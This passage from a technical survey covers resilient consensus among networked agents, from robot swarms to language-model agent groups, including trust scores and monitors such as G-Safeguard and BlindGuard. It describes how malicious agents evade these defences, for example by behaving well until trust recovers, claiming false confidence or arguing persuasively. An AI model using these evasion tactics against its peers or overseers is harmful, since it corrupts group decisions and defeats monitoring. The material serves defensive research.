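A different calculation gives a lower bound on robustness. It uses the second-smallest eigenvalue, μ, of a matrix with each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for each pair of linked agents and 0 elsewhere. Lee and Panagou cite the result that the network is at least ⌈μ/2⌉-robust. For a fully linked group of n agents, μ equals n, so the bound is exact. For the seven-agent network with 18 links, μ is at most 4, so the bound guarantees at most 2-robustness, although the network is 4-robust. An operator who relied on this bound alone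 would reject a network that can handle an attacker.

Sampling and machine-learning methods can estimate a network's robustness, but without a general guarantee. It is usually safer to start from a construction with known robustness and count the links each agent loses.

Another option is a protocol whose requirement is easier to check. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) has agents relay messages over two links and use the redundant copies to identify reliable ones. It proves that an operator can check the required redundancy in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the network. But the result covers compromised links, not malicious agents, because it assumes that every agent follows the protocol and that the attacker can only alter or drop up to F transmissions per time step.

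### Robots whose links change as they move

Mobile robots gain and lose links as the distances between them change, so an exhaustive check of the network's robustness after every move is impractical. Saulnier and colleagues instead divide the area into Voronoi cells, so that each robot's cell contains the points closer to it than to any other robot, and link robots whose cells touch. They prove that with more than two robots this network is always (2, 2)-robust, which is enough to tolerate one attacker that sends everyone the same value. With more than four robots, also linking each robot to its neighbours' neighbours makes the network (3, 3)-robust, which is enough to tolerate two such attackers. For eleven robots in two lines, this raises the number of links from 19 to 34, out of a possible 55.

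Adding links can make a network more vulnerable if F stays the same. In a simulation with 100 robots and two attackers, the benign robots agreed on a safe value over the sparser network with F = 1, probably because none of them had both attackers as neighbours. On the denser network, also with F = 1, they converged to an attacker's value because the extra links had put more robots in contact with both attackers. Setting F = 2 prevented this on the denser network. On the sparser one, however, a robot with only two neighbours then discarded both neighbours' values in every round, so its own value never changed.

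Filtering also slowed the spread of correct information. In another simulation, robots explored a hallway while an attacker reported walls that weren't there. With plain averaging, one benign robot's map appeared complete after 13 steps but included the false walls. With the filter, the same robot needed 26 steps, but its map was correct. A single neighbour's report was no longer enough to fill in an unknown part of the map, so the robots had to wait until several of them had information about it.

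A team that uses the Voronoi rule can restore a (2, 2)-robust network after expelling a suspect, even if the suspect was benign. The remaining robots redraw their cells, and the proof still applies as long as there are more than two of them. They must agree on who has left, and robots in touching cells must be able to communicate however far apart they are.

When limited range makes that impossible, part of a team may still be well enough connected. In *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025), each follower computes a flag from its neighbours' flags, starting from the leaders, and sets it to 1 if the flags it counts add up to at least 2F + 1. The followers with a flag of 1, together with the leaders and any attackers, form a part of the network that has the required robustness at that moment. The other followers have no such assurance until their links change.

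## Cutting links on accumulated evidence and restoring them

Filtering requires many links because agents judge a value only by how extreme it is, and a benign agent's value can be as extreme as an attacker's. Robots that communicate by radio can also measure the directions from which a signal arrives, and signals from the same device show nearly the same pattern. This can expose a *Sybil attack*, in which one robot poses as several. A single measurement is unreliable, but an agent can add up many, ignore a neighbour while the total suggests it is malicious, and use its values again if the total no longer does.

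### How the score works

Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, worked out what such scores can guarantee. With every message from neighbour j, agent i gets an observation α_ij between 0 and 1. A value above 1/2 suggests that j is benign, and a value below 1/2 suggests that it is malicious. Agent i keeps a running score:

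β_ij(t) = Σ (α_ij(k) − 1/2), summed over rounds k = 0 to t

In each round, a benign agent averages its own value with those of the neighbours whose score is zero or higher. It ignores the others but continues to score them.

Suppose the first four observations of a benign neighbour are 0.4, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The score goes from −0.1 to −0.3, back to −0.1 and then to 0.2. The agent therefore ignores this neighbour for three rounds and restores the link in the fourth.

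Individual observations may mislead, but the method assumes that they are right on average. Observations of benign neighbours must average 1/2 + d for some positive d, and observations of malicious neighbours must average less than 1/2. They must also be independent of one another. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives a bound after t observations:

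Pr[a benign neighbour's score is negative] ≤ exp(−2td²)

The same bound applies to the chance that an agent still trusts a malicious neighbour, with d replaced by the distance between that neighbour's average and 1/2.

With d = 0.1, the chance of wrongly ignoring a benign neighbour is at most 0.135 after 100 observations and 0.0025 after 300. With weaker evidence, d = 0.05, it takes 1,200 observations to lower that limit to 0.0025.

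The bound is conservative because it holds even for the most erratic observations possible. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) simulated vehicles for which d was also 0.1. About 35% of single observations of a benign vehicle were misleading, but by a normal approximation, the chance of a negative score after 100 observations is only about 1 in 10,000. Yemini and colleagues also give a tighter bound for when the variance is known.

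### What the scores guarantee

The chance of a mistake falls so quickly that its sum over all future rounds is finite. Therefore, with probability 1, the agents make only finitely many mistakes. After the last mistake, which happens at an unknown time, every benign agent averages with all its benign neighbours and no others, so the benign agents converge to a common value.

The proof sets no limit on the number of malicious agents. In the simulations of Yemini and colleagues, 15 benign agents faced up to 30 malicious ones, each linked to every benign agent. Under the classical connectivity condition, this network could tolerate only two malicious agents. When the benign agents collected observations for 150 rounds before averaging, the malicious agents hardly changed the result, whether they sent the highest allowed value or values close to the benign average.

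This is consistent with the classical impossibility proofs, which concern receivers that rely only on messages. Radio measurements give a receiver information that the messages don't contain.

The remaining condition is that the benign agents are connected to each other by paths that contain no malicious agents. In the row of five, if C is malicious, the two sides stay divided even if the scores are perfect, because the only route between them runs through C.

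This condition is still much weaker than robustness. The two groups of four, which fail to agree under the W-MSR filter, would reach agreement with trust scores because the eight agents are connected and the scores don't depend on how extreme a value is.

However, the agreed value may lie outside the benign agents' starting range. An agent that trusts an attacker early on moves towards the attacker's value, and one that ignores a benign neighbour gives its value too little weight. Yemini and colleagues prove only that the result lies within the combined range of benign and malicious values. Trust scores therefore guarantee agreement, but not within the benign range. W-MSR keeps benign agents within that range in every network, but it guarantees agreement only in robust ones.

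The agents can reduce the shift by collecting observations for T₀ rounds before they start averaging. The bound on the shift shrinks exponentially with T₀, but it is too loose to be useful for the simulated group. Even at T₀ = 150, it allows a shift far larger than the whole range of permitted values, so the evidence that 150 rounds were enough comes from the simulations.

### Removing the effects of a mistake

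Restoring a link doesn't correct the effect on agents' values of the time when the score was wrong. *Trustworthy Distributed Average Consensus based on Locally Assessed Trust Evaluations* (Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García, 2023) gives a method for correcting it. Every agent broadcasts the running total of its values instead of the latest value. When an agent stops trusting a neighbour, it subtracts everything it received from that neighbour and adds back everything it sent to it. If it later trusts the neighbour again, it reverses both corrections.

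Suppose an agent starts at 10, its only neighbour sends 60, and the neighbour's value has a weight of 1/5. After one round the agent holds 10 + (60 − 10)/5 = 20. If it then cuts the neighbour, it adds a correction of (10 − 60)/5 = −10 and returns to 10.

The corrections still work in a larger group, where an attacker's influence may already have spread through several benign agents. Once all the trust decisions are correct, the amount one benign agent has gained over a link equals the amount the benign agent at the other end has lost. The benign values therefore add up to their original total, and the benign agents converge to the exact average of their starting values. As before, the benign agents must be connected among themselves. Their trust decisions may change any number of times but must eventually become and remain correct.

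### How long to wait

Without such corrections, a group that starts averaging too early may reach a wrong result, and one that waits too long may not decide in time. In the two groups of four, each agent scores four neighbours, for 32 scores in all. With d = 0.1, the agents would have to wait about 500 rounds before the bound on the chance of any further mistake falls below 8%. If they could trust one another from the start, averaging would bring the two groups within 0.1 of each other in ten rounds.

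Ballotta and Yemini (2024), in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended Version)*, replace the waiting period with a gradual start. Each agent updates its value by

x_i(t+1) = λ_t · x_i(0) + (1 − λ_t) · (average of its own value and its trusted neighbours' values)

The weight λ_t starts near 1, which keeps the agent close to its starting value while its scores are unreliable, and then falls towards zero. With λ_t = 0.9e^(−0.015t), the weight is 0.20 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 300. It has to approach zero because a constant weight would keep tying each agent to its starting value and generally prevent agreement.

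Ballotta and colleagues tested this on two simulated platoons of ten benign vehicles each. The benign vehicles had to agree on a common speed while ten malicious vehicles reported the maximum of 40. Losing any link between benign vehicles would have split the group. The researchers compared a waiting period of 200 rounds with the gradual start described above, using a schedule they chose because it failed about as often as the waiting period. A run failed if it ended more than 0.1 from the correct speed. Failed runs had a smaller average error with the gradual start (0.58) than with the waiting period (4.1). Over all runs, the average error was 0.027 with the gradual start and 0.14 with the waiting period.

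The schedule still has to suit the quality of the evidence, which the agents may not know beforehand. A slower decline in λ_t gives a more accurate result but delays agreement. If each agent chooses its own schedule instead, the group misses the correct value even without attackers.

Agents can also shorten the wait by taking several observations per round, as in *Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment* (2025). At ten per round, 300 observations take 30 rounds, as long as the extra observations are independent.

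*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how caution affected language-model agents in a game where they use up resources to verify their teammates' work. The agent that formed trust fastest and committed to decisions won every scenario with adversity. The agent that never formed trust lost all of them, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. This shows that checking everything can be worse than sometimes trusting the wrong teammate, but the game's designers set that penalty, so the result can't be used to decide how long other groups should wait.

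### Attackers that behave well most of the time

A fixed threshold of zero fails against an attacker that misbehaves only occasionally. Suppose observations average 0.4 when it attacks and 0.6 when it doesn't, and it attacks in one round out of five. Its observations then average 0.56, so its score rises by an average of 0.06 per round and no agent ever cuts it off. An attacker can also build up a high score before it attacks. After 300 rounds of good behaviour its score is about 30, and it can then attack for about 300 rounds before the score turns negative.

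In *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025) instead have each agent compare its neighbours with one another. The agent ignores any neighbour whose score trails the highest by more than a threshold, which changes over time. A benign neighbour's score rises by 0.1 per round in this example, so the occasional attacker falls behind by 0.04 per round. Chance differences between benign neighbours grow more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the attacker's gap eventually exceeds them.

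The chance of misclassification again falls almost exponentially. The proof requires that attackers attack with at least some minimum frequency and that the benign agents still be connected among themselves. The connectivity condition also ensures that every agent has at least one benign neighbour to compare the others with.

### When messages are the only evidence

Messages alone can provide good evidence if agents follow a known rule. An averaging agent's next value follows from the values it received, so Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García have agents check their neighbours using occasional information from the neighbours' neighbours. No comparable rule determines what a language model should write next, so an agent has to judge its neighbours by the quality of their messages.

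Message history can still help agents judge which peers are reliable. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), language models tried to pick the most reliable of four peers from past interactions. Most chose correctly more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. On the harder science questions of GPQA, larger models such as GPT-5-mini were right more than 85% of the time, while two small Qwen models were right 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

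If a cut stops an agent's messages from arriving, that agent's score can no longer change, so a wrong cut becomes permanent. In the simulation by Ballotta and colleagues, permanent cuts would have removed about 35% of benign links after the first observation. With continued scoring, nearly all of those links are restored.

Learning theorists study this problem as *apple tasting*. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024), a learner finds out whether it judged an item correctly only if it accepts the item, just as a person has to taste an apple to know whether it is good. One remedy is to check some of the skipped cases at random. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies this to a program that decides when to consult an expert.

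A group can do the same by probing agents it has cut. Suppose a benign agent has a score of −1 and gains 0.1 per observation on average. It needs about ten observations to recover, which takes about 100 rounds if the group probes it in one round out of ten.

Another option is to keep receiving a suspected agent's messages without using them, as Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García's agents do. This is harmless when the messages are numbers, because a value left out of the average has no effect. But a language model may be influenced by any text it reads, so a separate monitor would have to read the messages and keep them from the other agents.

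Some systems let distrust fade without new evidence. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the gap between an agent's trust score and the neutral value of 0.5 halves every 30 days, so a score of 0.1 rises to 0.3 after one month and 0.4 after two. If a group cut links to agents whose scores fell below a threshold, fading alone would restore those links only if the threshold was below 0.5. It would also restore links to attackers on the same schedule as links to benign agents.

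With probing or continued listening, an attacker judged by its text can write helpful messages until its score recovers, then attack again. This violates the assumption by Ballotta and colleagues that no sender can manipulate the observations attached to its own messages. A fake identity cannot escape radio detection this way, because its signal still comes from the same device however well it behaves.

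Conversations between language models may also be too short for weak evidence to add up. In the 50 rounds that Berdoz and colleagues allow, an advantage of 0.1 lowers the bound only to 0.37, and reaching 0.0025 would take an advantage of about 0.245. Repeated mistakes make this harder because they are not independent. If 300 observations came in runs of ten identical ones, they would count as only 30 independent ones, and the bound would be 0.55 instead of 0.0025.

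## Filtering messages among language-model agents

A filter evaluates each round's messages separately, so it doesn't need evidence to build up first. This suits the short conversations of language models, and several research teams tested filters on them in 2026. In fully linked groups, discarding benign messages often helped the agents agree.

### Groups that stall without a filter

Berdoz and colleagues used no filter, so their game provides a rough baseline for a defence to improve on. Without attackers, 41.6% of runs reached valid consensus overall, but the rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and only 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. The agents had no reason to prefer to agree on one number over another, so conflicting interests cannot explain these failures.

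Adding even one attacker to a group of eight benign Qwen3-14B agents made valid consensus much rarer. With one to four attackers, most of the additional failures were timeouts. These attackers were weaker than those the theory allows, because they had to send every agent the same message and could not block other agents' messages.

The two-thirds stopping rule probably accounts for some of the stalls, because the total includes the attackers, whose instructions recommended voting to continue. If the attackers follow that advice, a group with one attacker needs six of its eight benign agents to vote to stop, and a group with two needs seven. With three or four attackers, it needs all eight, so a single hesitant benign agent keeps the game going.

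The benign agents' instructions may have made them hesitate to vote to stop. One line required all agents to propose the same value to win, while another required only the benign agents to match. An agent that took the first line literally would never vote to stop while an attacker proposed a different value.

### Trimming the highest and lowest numbers

Anand and Pappas removed the vote. Their groups play a fixed number of rounds and succeed if all fifteen benign agents end on the same whole number from 0 to 50. The agents run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a very small model, and see only the proposals from the previous round. They have instructions to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. Some attackers push towards the top of the range and others towards the bottom, to keep the benign agents apart.

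In classical theory, fifteen benign agents can tolerate up to seven attackers when all agents are linked to one another. The unfiltered groups often failed with far fewer. With the filter, the success rate was close to 100%. The table shows the share of successful runs at three temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). In these runs, f, the number of proposals dropped from each end, was equal to the true number of attackers.

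| Temperature | No attackers, unfiltered | Two attackers, unfiltered | Two attackers, filtered | Four attackers, unfiltered | Four attackers, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 72%. The unfiltered figures vary considerably for the same reason. But the gap between filtered and unfiltered groups is too large and consistent to be noise.

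With six attackers, the unfiltered groups never agreed, even when they had twenty or thirty rounds instead of ten, while the filtered groups reached agreement by round ten.

The filter kept working even when there were more attackers than the theory allows. Anand and Pappas explain that the attackers kept proposing extreme numbers, which the filter removes, and that nobody had told them about the filter. They expect that an attacker proposing numbers inside the benign range could get past it.

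Anand and Pappas also tested a network with some links missing, the one that meets the partition condition for up to four attackers. With four or fewer attackers, the unfiltered agents already agreed most of the time, and the filter matched or slightly improved on this. Anand and Pappas suggest that such a well-connected network is robust enough without help, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the unfiltered agents did badly in a fully linked network, which is at least as robust as any other of its size. Perhaps the models did better with fewer proposals to read, but the experiment did not test this.

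### Why too strong a filter did no harm

A defender rarely knows how many attackers there are, so Anand and Pappas also fixed f at 6 and varied the actual number of attackers. The network was again fully linked.

| True number of attackers | Unfiltered | Filter set for six attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

In the top row, where no agent is malicious, the filter discards twelve benign proposals per agent in every round, yet agreement rises from 60% to 100%.

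Anand and Pappas point out that the surviving proposals lie close together. In a fully linked group, they are also nearly the same for everyone. Suppose the fifteen agents' numbers, from lowest to highest, are v₁ to v₁₅, and each agent filters the fourteen numbers it receives from the others. An agent whose own number is among the lowest seven is left with v₈ and v₉, an agent among the highest seven is left with v₇ and v₈, and the middle agent is left with v₇ and v₉. Every model reads two of the same three numbers, so the filter has solved most of the coordination problem before the models start writing.

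The theory of averaging agents also predicts that this setting is harmless, because the fifteen fully linked benign agents are 8-robust and F = 6 requires only 7-robustness.

On a sparser network, agents receive different lists, and the middle values of those lists can be far apart. In the two groups of four, even f = 1 makes each agent discard its only message from the other group, so overestimating by a single attacker permanently prevents the eight benign agents from reaching agreement. With f = 2, they would have no messages left, since the filter removes four and each agent receives only four. Anand and Pappas tried the excessive setting only on the fully linked network, so their result does not justify setting f high on a sparse one.

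### The filter controls what a model reads, not what it writes

Under W-MSR, benign agents stay within their starting range because they average the values left after filtering. A language model that reads those values doesn't have to average them. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters changed their confidence in a claim after hearing from a peer. Over 73,080 exchanges, the models often ended up outside the range between their own starting confidence and the peer's. For example, an agent that is 40% sure and hears from one that is 60% sure might move to 70% or drop to 35%.

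No choice of averaging weights can produce either move, so the proofs about filtered averaging don't cover such agents. A program could reject any number outside the range spanned by the agent's own value and the values it kept. This would restore the safety guarantee but not the agreement guarantee, because an agent could still keep its current value.

These are small models, and larger ones may behave more like averagers. Anand and Pappas's near-perfect results show that agents can agree in practice without the guarantee, but a later experiment found that their success depends on the model and the prompt.

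Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, had three benign agents running on Qwen3.5-9B try to agree on a position between 0 and 20 within ten rounds. Without an attacker or a defence, they succeeded in 45.8% of games. A filter that hid neighbours less confident than the receiver raised agreement to 71.5%. Another filter used a model to score every response for reliability and dropped at most one neighbour that scored below the receiver. It lowered agreement to 25.1% with no attacker present.

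This version of the scoring filter removed a rejected neighbour's message but left its number visible, so hiding numbers did not cause the harm. The other change was a new prompt, which showed agents the scores and allowed them to keep their own response if appropriate. The prompt is a likely cause, because a group choosing an arbitrary number can't agree unless members are willing to change their numbers. Scores can't help much either when no number is more correct than another.

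### Scoring answers instead of sorting numbers

Answers in words can't be ordered from highest to lowest, so a filter for them needs another way to rank messages. Both filters in that experiment were adapted from earlier methods for answering questions, where some answers are better than others.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the confidence filter, called CP-WBFT. Each agent adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. Either the agents state their confidence, or a small classifier estimates it from their internal activations.

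The method did very well in the main tests, even though six of the seven agents were "Byzantine". On ten school mathematics problems, the version that reads activations raised the share of agents with a correct answer from 14% to 100% in a fully linked group. But the six agents ran on a weaker model and reported their confidence honestly, so they were not really attackers. Zheng and colleagues had also picked problems that the stronger model tended to solve and the weaker one tended to fail.

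The results do show how much links matter for spreading a correct answer. With the same classifier, the final share of correct answers was 43% in a chain and 29% in a star with a weaker agent at its centre. These are three sevenths and two sevenths, exactly the shares expected if the only strong agent convinced its direct neighbours and nobody else.

Lee and colleagues designed Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC) for attackers that lie about their confidence. Each agent first answers the question and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1. It then repeats the following steps for six rounds:

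1. It sends its answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. It scores each answer it received. The prompt asks it to solve the problem itself first, and the sender's stated confidence plays no part.
3. Of the answers that score below its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and revises its own. It may also keep it.

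Suppose F = 3, an agent gives its own answer a score of 0.7, and its six neighbours' answers get scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The agent drops the answers scored 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If it had given its own answer 0.3, it would have dropped only the one scored 0.2. An agent therefore tends to drop fewer of its neighbours' answers when it is less sure of its own.

With SAC, seven agents make 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 model calls per question, compared with 7 if each agent answers once without communicating.

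### How Self-Anchored Consensus performed

Most tests used four agents on a strong model, two on a weak one and one attacker. The attacker sent answers to unrelated questions and claimed a confidence of 1.0. In the last test in the table, Lee and colleagues combined four agents on GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable model in the study, with three attackers and no weak agents. The figures are for fully linked groups with F = 3.

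| Test | Strong model | Strong agents' accuracy with CP-WBFT | Strong agents' accuracy with SAC | Benign majority correct, CP-WBFT | Benign majority correct, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% | 49% | 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% | 17% | 83% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% | 47% | 75% |
| Five commonsense benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | 53% → 38% | 53% → 56% | 38% | 56% |
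| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% | 10% | 93% |

SAC prevented the collapse that a lying attacker caused under CP-WBFT. It also worked when Lee and colleagues replaced the weak agents with more attackers. With one, two or three attackers among seven agents, the benign majority was right on 83% to 97% of 30 MATH problems, and accuracy did not fall steadily as attackers were added.

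The comparison somewhat favours SAC, because a false confidence of 1.0 is the ideal attack on a method that trusts stated confidence. Ju and colleagues prevented this attack by having a program compute each agent's confidence from the probabilities of the words it produced. In their debates, an attacker trained to be persuasive lowered accuracy from 69% to 25% when there was no defence. Accuracy was 32% with the confidence filter, 37% with SAC's scoring and 46% with a filter that dropped the least-supported dissenting answer. Without an attacker, accuracy was about 68% with each of the three filters, so discarding benign messages barely reduced these groups' accuracy.

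The method that worked best in those debates was training the benign agents to prefer the answers they would have given without an attacker. Ju and colleagues did this without discarding any messages. The trained agents scored 71% in normal debates and 69% under attack.

Agents sometimes did worse with SAC than without communicating. The four GPT-5.6-sol agents solved every HMMT problem by themselves, but only 93% after six rounds of filtered discussion with three attackers. On AIME, the strong agents lost seven points. They would have done better to ignore everyone, and a group whose members are all that capable has little use for the links that the filter protects. Communicating helped on MATH-500, where the weak agents went from 42% to 55% and the strong ones improved too.

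The answers did not always settle, either. RTE is a benchmark in which models decide whether one statement follows from another. In fully linked groups, the strong agents' accuracy on it started at 79% and was 70, 77, 70, 78, 69 and 79% after the six rounds. Stopping one round earlier would have given a result of 69% instead of 79%. Lee and colleagues report accuracy rather than how often the agents agree, but swings this large mean many agents were still changing their answers.

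### Does (F + 1)-robustness keep benign agents connected?

Lee and colleagues recommend an (F + 1)-robust network for SAC. They argue that the reliable agents in such a network stay connected even after every agent has dropped F messages, so the group can't split into parts that settle on different answers. They base this on Zhang and Sundaram's link-removal lemma, by which some agent can still reach all the others after these losses.

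The lemma concerns the whole network, attackers included, so the agent that reaches all the others may be an attacker. The GPT-5.6-sol test, for example, had four benign agents, three attackers and F = 3. If each benign agent's filter drops the messages from its three benign neighbours, the benign agents receive messages only from attackers and are split into four fragments of one agent each. This can happen even though the network is fully linked and has the highest robustness possible for seven agents. The lemma still holds, because any attacker that keeps sending to everyone reaches the whole group.

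Filtering would stop benign agents from reaching agreement only if the scoring were very bad. If the four agents all hold the same correct answer, each should score the others' answers about as highly as its own and drop none of them. This is probably why the GPT-5.6-sol agents did so well.

Benign agents are more vulnerable when they disagree, and a single attacker is then enough to keep them from agreeing. Suppose that three of six benign agents answer 12, the other three answer 15, and the attacker answers 13. The agents are fully linked and F = 3. Each benign agent scores its own camp's answer 0.8, the attacker's 0.5 and the other camp's 0.3. It therefore drops the other camp's three answers and keeps the attacker's. This cuts the two camps off from each other, like the two groups of four. The attacker's answer only has to score slightly higher than the opposing camp's.

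Lee and colleagues count an agent with wrong answers as faulty, even if it follows the protocol. Under that definition, this group has more faulty members than F allows, so the example is outside their assumptions. But such a group could well occur in their experiments, where the strong agents often got a fifth or more of the questions wrong. The camp with the wrong answer also has the greater need to hear from the other camp.

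A correct condition has to count both kinds of loss. If a benign agent has up to u malicious neighbours and the filter drops up to F benign ones, it loses u + F useful links. The benign agents are then certain to keep a spanning tree among themselves if

r ≥ u + F + 1.

With u = F, this is the same (2F + 1)-robustness that guarantees agreement under W-MSR.

Seven agents can be at most 4-robust, so u + F can be at most 3. With one attacker, a group of seven would have to lower F to 2. Each agent in the example would then drop only two of the three opposing answers and read the third. To keep F = 3 and be safe against three attackers near each agent, a group needs 7-robustness, which requires at least thirteen members. Even then, the condition ensures that messages can get through but doesn't guarantee that the models will act on them.

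The experiments can't show how much this matters on sparse networks. Lee and colleagues tested three kinds of network and found little difference between them, which they take as support for their condition. But all their seven-agent networks were 4-robust, which requires at least 18 of the 21 possible links. These networks were all close to fully linked, so the similar results are weak evidence about networks with, say, half their links.

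### Agents that are too sure of a wrong answer

Lee and colleagues name overconfidence as a key way SAC could fail. An agent that is sure of a wrong answer gives its neighbours' correct answers low scores, drops them and stays wrong. Some agents in their minimum-link network have only four neighbours, so they can discard three correct answers in one round and have one message left to read.

With SAC in the minimum-link network, the weak agents, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, solved 22% of the 100 MATH problems before the discussion and 26% after it, although most of the other agents were strong ones that were right nearly 80% of the time. Under CP-WBFT, the weak agents' accuracy rose from 25% to 58%, because they copied more confident neighbours without judging the answers themselves. The weak agents in SAC may have dropped the correct answers, or they may have read them and not been persuaded,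 and the accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

In the experiments in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups of agents that started out mostly right converged on the truth, while groups that started out mostly wrong became confident in their shared mistake. A filter that blocks harmful changes of mind could prevent that false confidence, but only if it scored at least about 0.96 at telling correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored at most 0.89 at judging whether their own answers were correct, and a filter with that score still left groups stuck on a confident wrong answer for between 41% and 98% of the hardest questions.

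Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only groups of seven and nine, with one kind of attacker behaviour and questions that take a single answer, and did not try longer tasks, tools or networks that change. Their attackers were also unconvincing, since a capable model can easily reject an answer to an unrelated question. The attackers that Ju and colleagues trained argued for a plausible wrong answer, and against them the same kind of scoring recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy.

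## Detecting suspect language-model agents and cutting them off

Another kind of defence places a single detector outside the group. The detector reads everything the agents write, scores each agent and cuts the links of those it suspects. The agents no longer have to filter each other's messages, but mistakes do more harm. When the detector wrongly flags a benign agent, everyone stops receiving that agent's messages, whereas a filtering mistake loses one message for one agent.

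### Learning from labelled attackers

G-Safeguard, a detector by Wang and colleagues, runs at the end of each round. It first turns the conversation into a graph of utterances. A small language model converts everything each agent has written so far into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each link between agents also gets a vector, computed from the messages sent along it.

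Each layer of a graph neural network then updates every agent's vector by combining it with the vectors of the agents that send it messages and of the links that carry them. After two layers, the vector also reflects what the senders received from their own neighbours. A final step turns each vector into a probability that the agent is under attack. G-Safeguard flags the agents with a high probability and deletes their outgoing links for the next round.

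Wang and colleagues trained the neural network on labelled conversations to pick out agents they had instructed to spread wrong answers. The conversations came from groups running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but the detector also reduced most attacks in groups running on other models. A version trained on groups of eight worked in groups of up to 80. In a group of 65, it lowered the share of misbehaving agents after three rounds from 51% to 12%.

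G-Safeguard is also meant to catch benign agents that an attacker has already convinced, because they pass the false answer on. Cutting off such an agent is correct by G-Safeguard's own standard, but the group still loses a benign agent that could relay messages. The defence removes more benign agents the further an attack has spread before the detector acts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents will already have been misled when the detector acts, since it needs a round of conversation first.

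A flagged agent keeps receiving messages and writing replies. The detector can score it again after the next round, so a wrong cut doesn't have to be permanent. But the agent's vector covers its whole history, so the text that led to the flag may still count against it.

### Learning without examples of attacks

Miao and colleagues object that operators seldom have labelled examples of attackers to train a detector on, and that new attacks may differ from earlier ones. In one test, they trained G-Safeguard on attacks made through an agent's instructions and tried it on attacks made through an agent's memory. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random attacker higher than a random benign agent, was only 60% to 64%, while guessing would give 50%. Their own detector, BlindGuard, reached 73% to 79% on the same attacks.

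BlindGuard trains only on ordinary conversations, as follows:

1. It converts each agent's reply into a vector. To this it attaches the average vector of the agent's neighbours and the average vector of the whole group.
2. It picks some agents at random and corrupts their vectors by adding noise in a random direction. The noise is 0.8 times as long as the original vector.
3. It trains a small neural network to compress the three vectors into one, z, so that ordinary agents end up with similar z vectors and corrupted agents with different ones.

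In use, BlindGuard gives agent i in a group of N the score

s_i = −(1/N) · Σ_j sim(z_i, z_j)

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a group has five benign agents and three attackers. The similarity is 0.9 between any two benign agents, 0.5 between any two attackers and 0.1 between a benign agent and an attacker. Each agent's similarity of 1 with itself also counts, so a benign agent scores −(1 + 3.6 + 0.3)/8 = −0.61 and an attacker scores −(1 + 1.0 + 0.5)/8 = −0.31. The attackers have the higher scores, so BlindGuard flags them.

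BlindGuard looks for agents that differ from the rest of the group, whether or not their messages are harmful. Miao and colleagues found that it sometimes flagged benign agents that set out a calculation in an unusual format or introduced an assumption the others hadn't made. A lone agent with the right answer could look suspicious for the same reason if most of the group was wrong. Detection also weakens when malicious text resembles benign text.

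The main version of BlindGuard flags the three agents with the highest scores in every round. Miao and colleagues fixed the number because some detectors might otherwise flag every agent and stop all communication. Their tests also always contain exactly three attackers, in groups of eight according to *SAIGuard*, which copies the setup. An operator would not normally know the number of attackers, so BlindGuard has useful information in these tests that it would lack in practice.

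Despite its "bidirectional" label, BlindGuard cuts only outgoing links in both its formula and its pseudocode. The final majority vote also counts every agent's answer, including those of flagged agents. A benign agent flagged by mistake can therefore no longer influence the discussion, but it can still follow it and vote. It loses less than it would in a quorum protocol, where an isolated agent's vote never arrives.

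Miao and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the budget with a threshold, flagging agents whose score reaches 0.5. By the formula above, three agents out of eight can never all score that high, so this version presumably rescales the scores. It did about as well as the fixed budget in chains and trees. It did worse in stars, where attacks through instructions succeeded 27% of the time instead of 22%, and attacks through memory 16% instead of 9%. They do not report how many agents this version flagged, so the results don't show whether a threshold spares benign agents.

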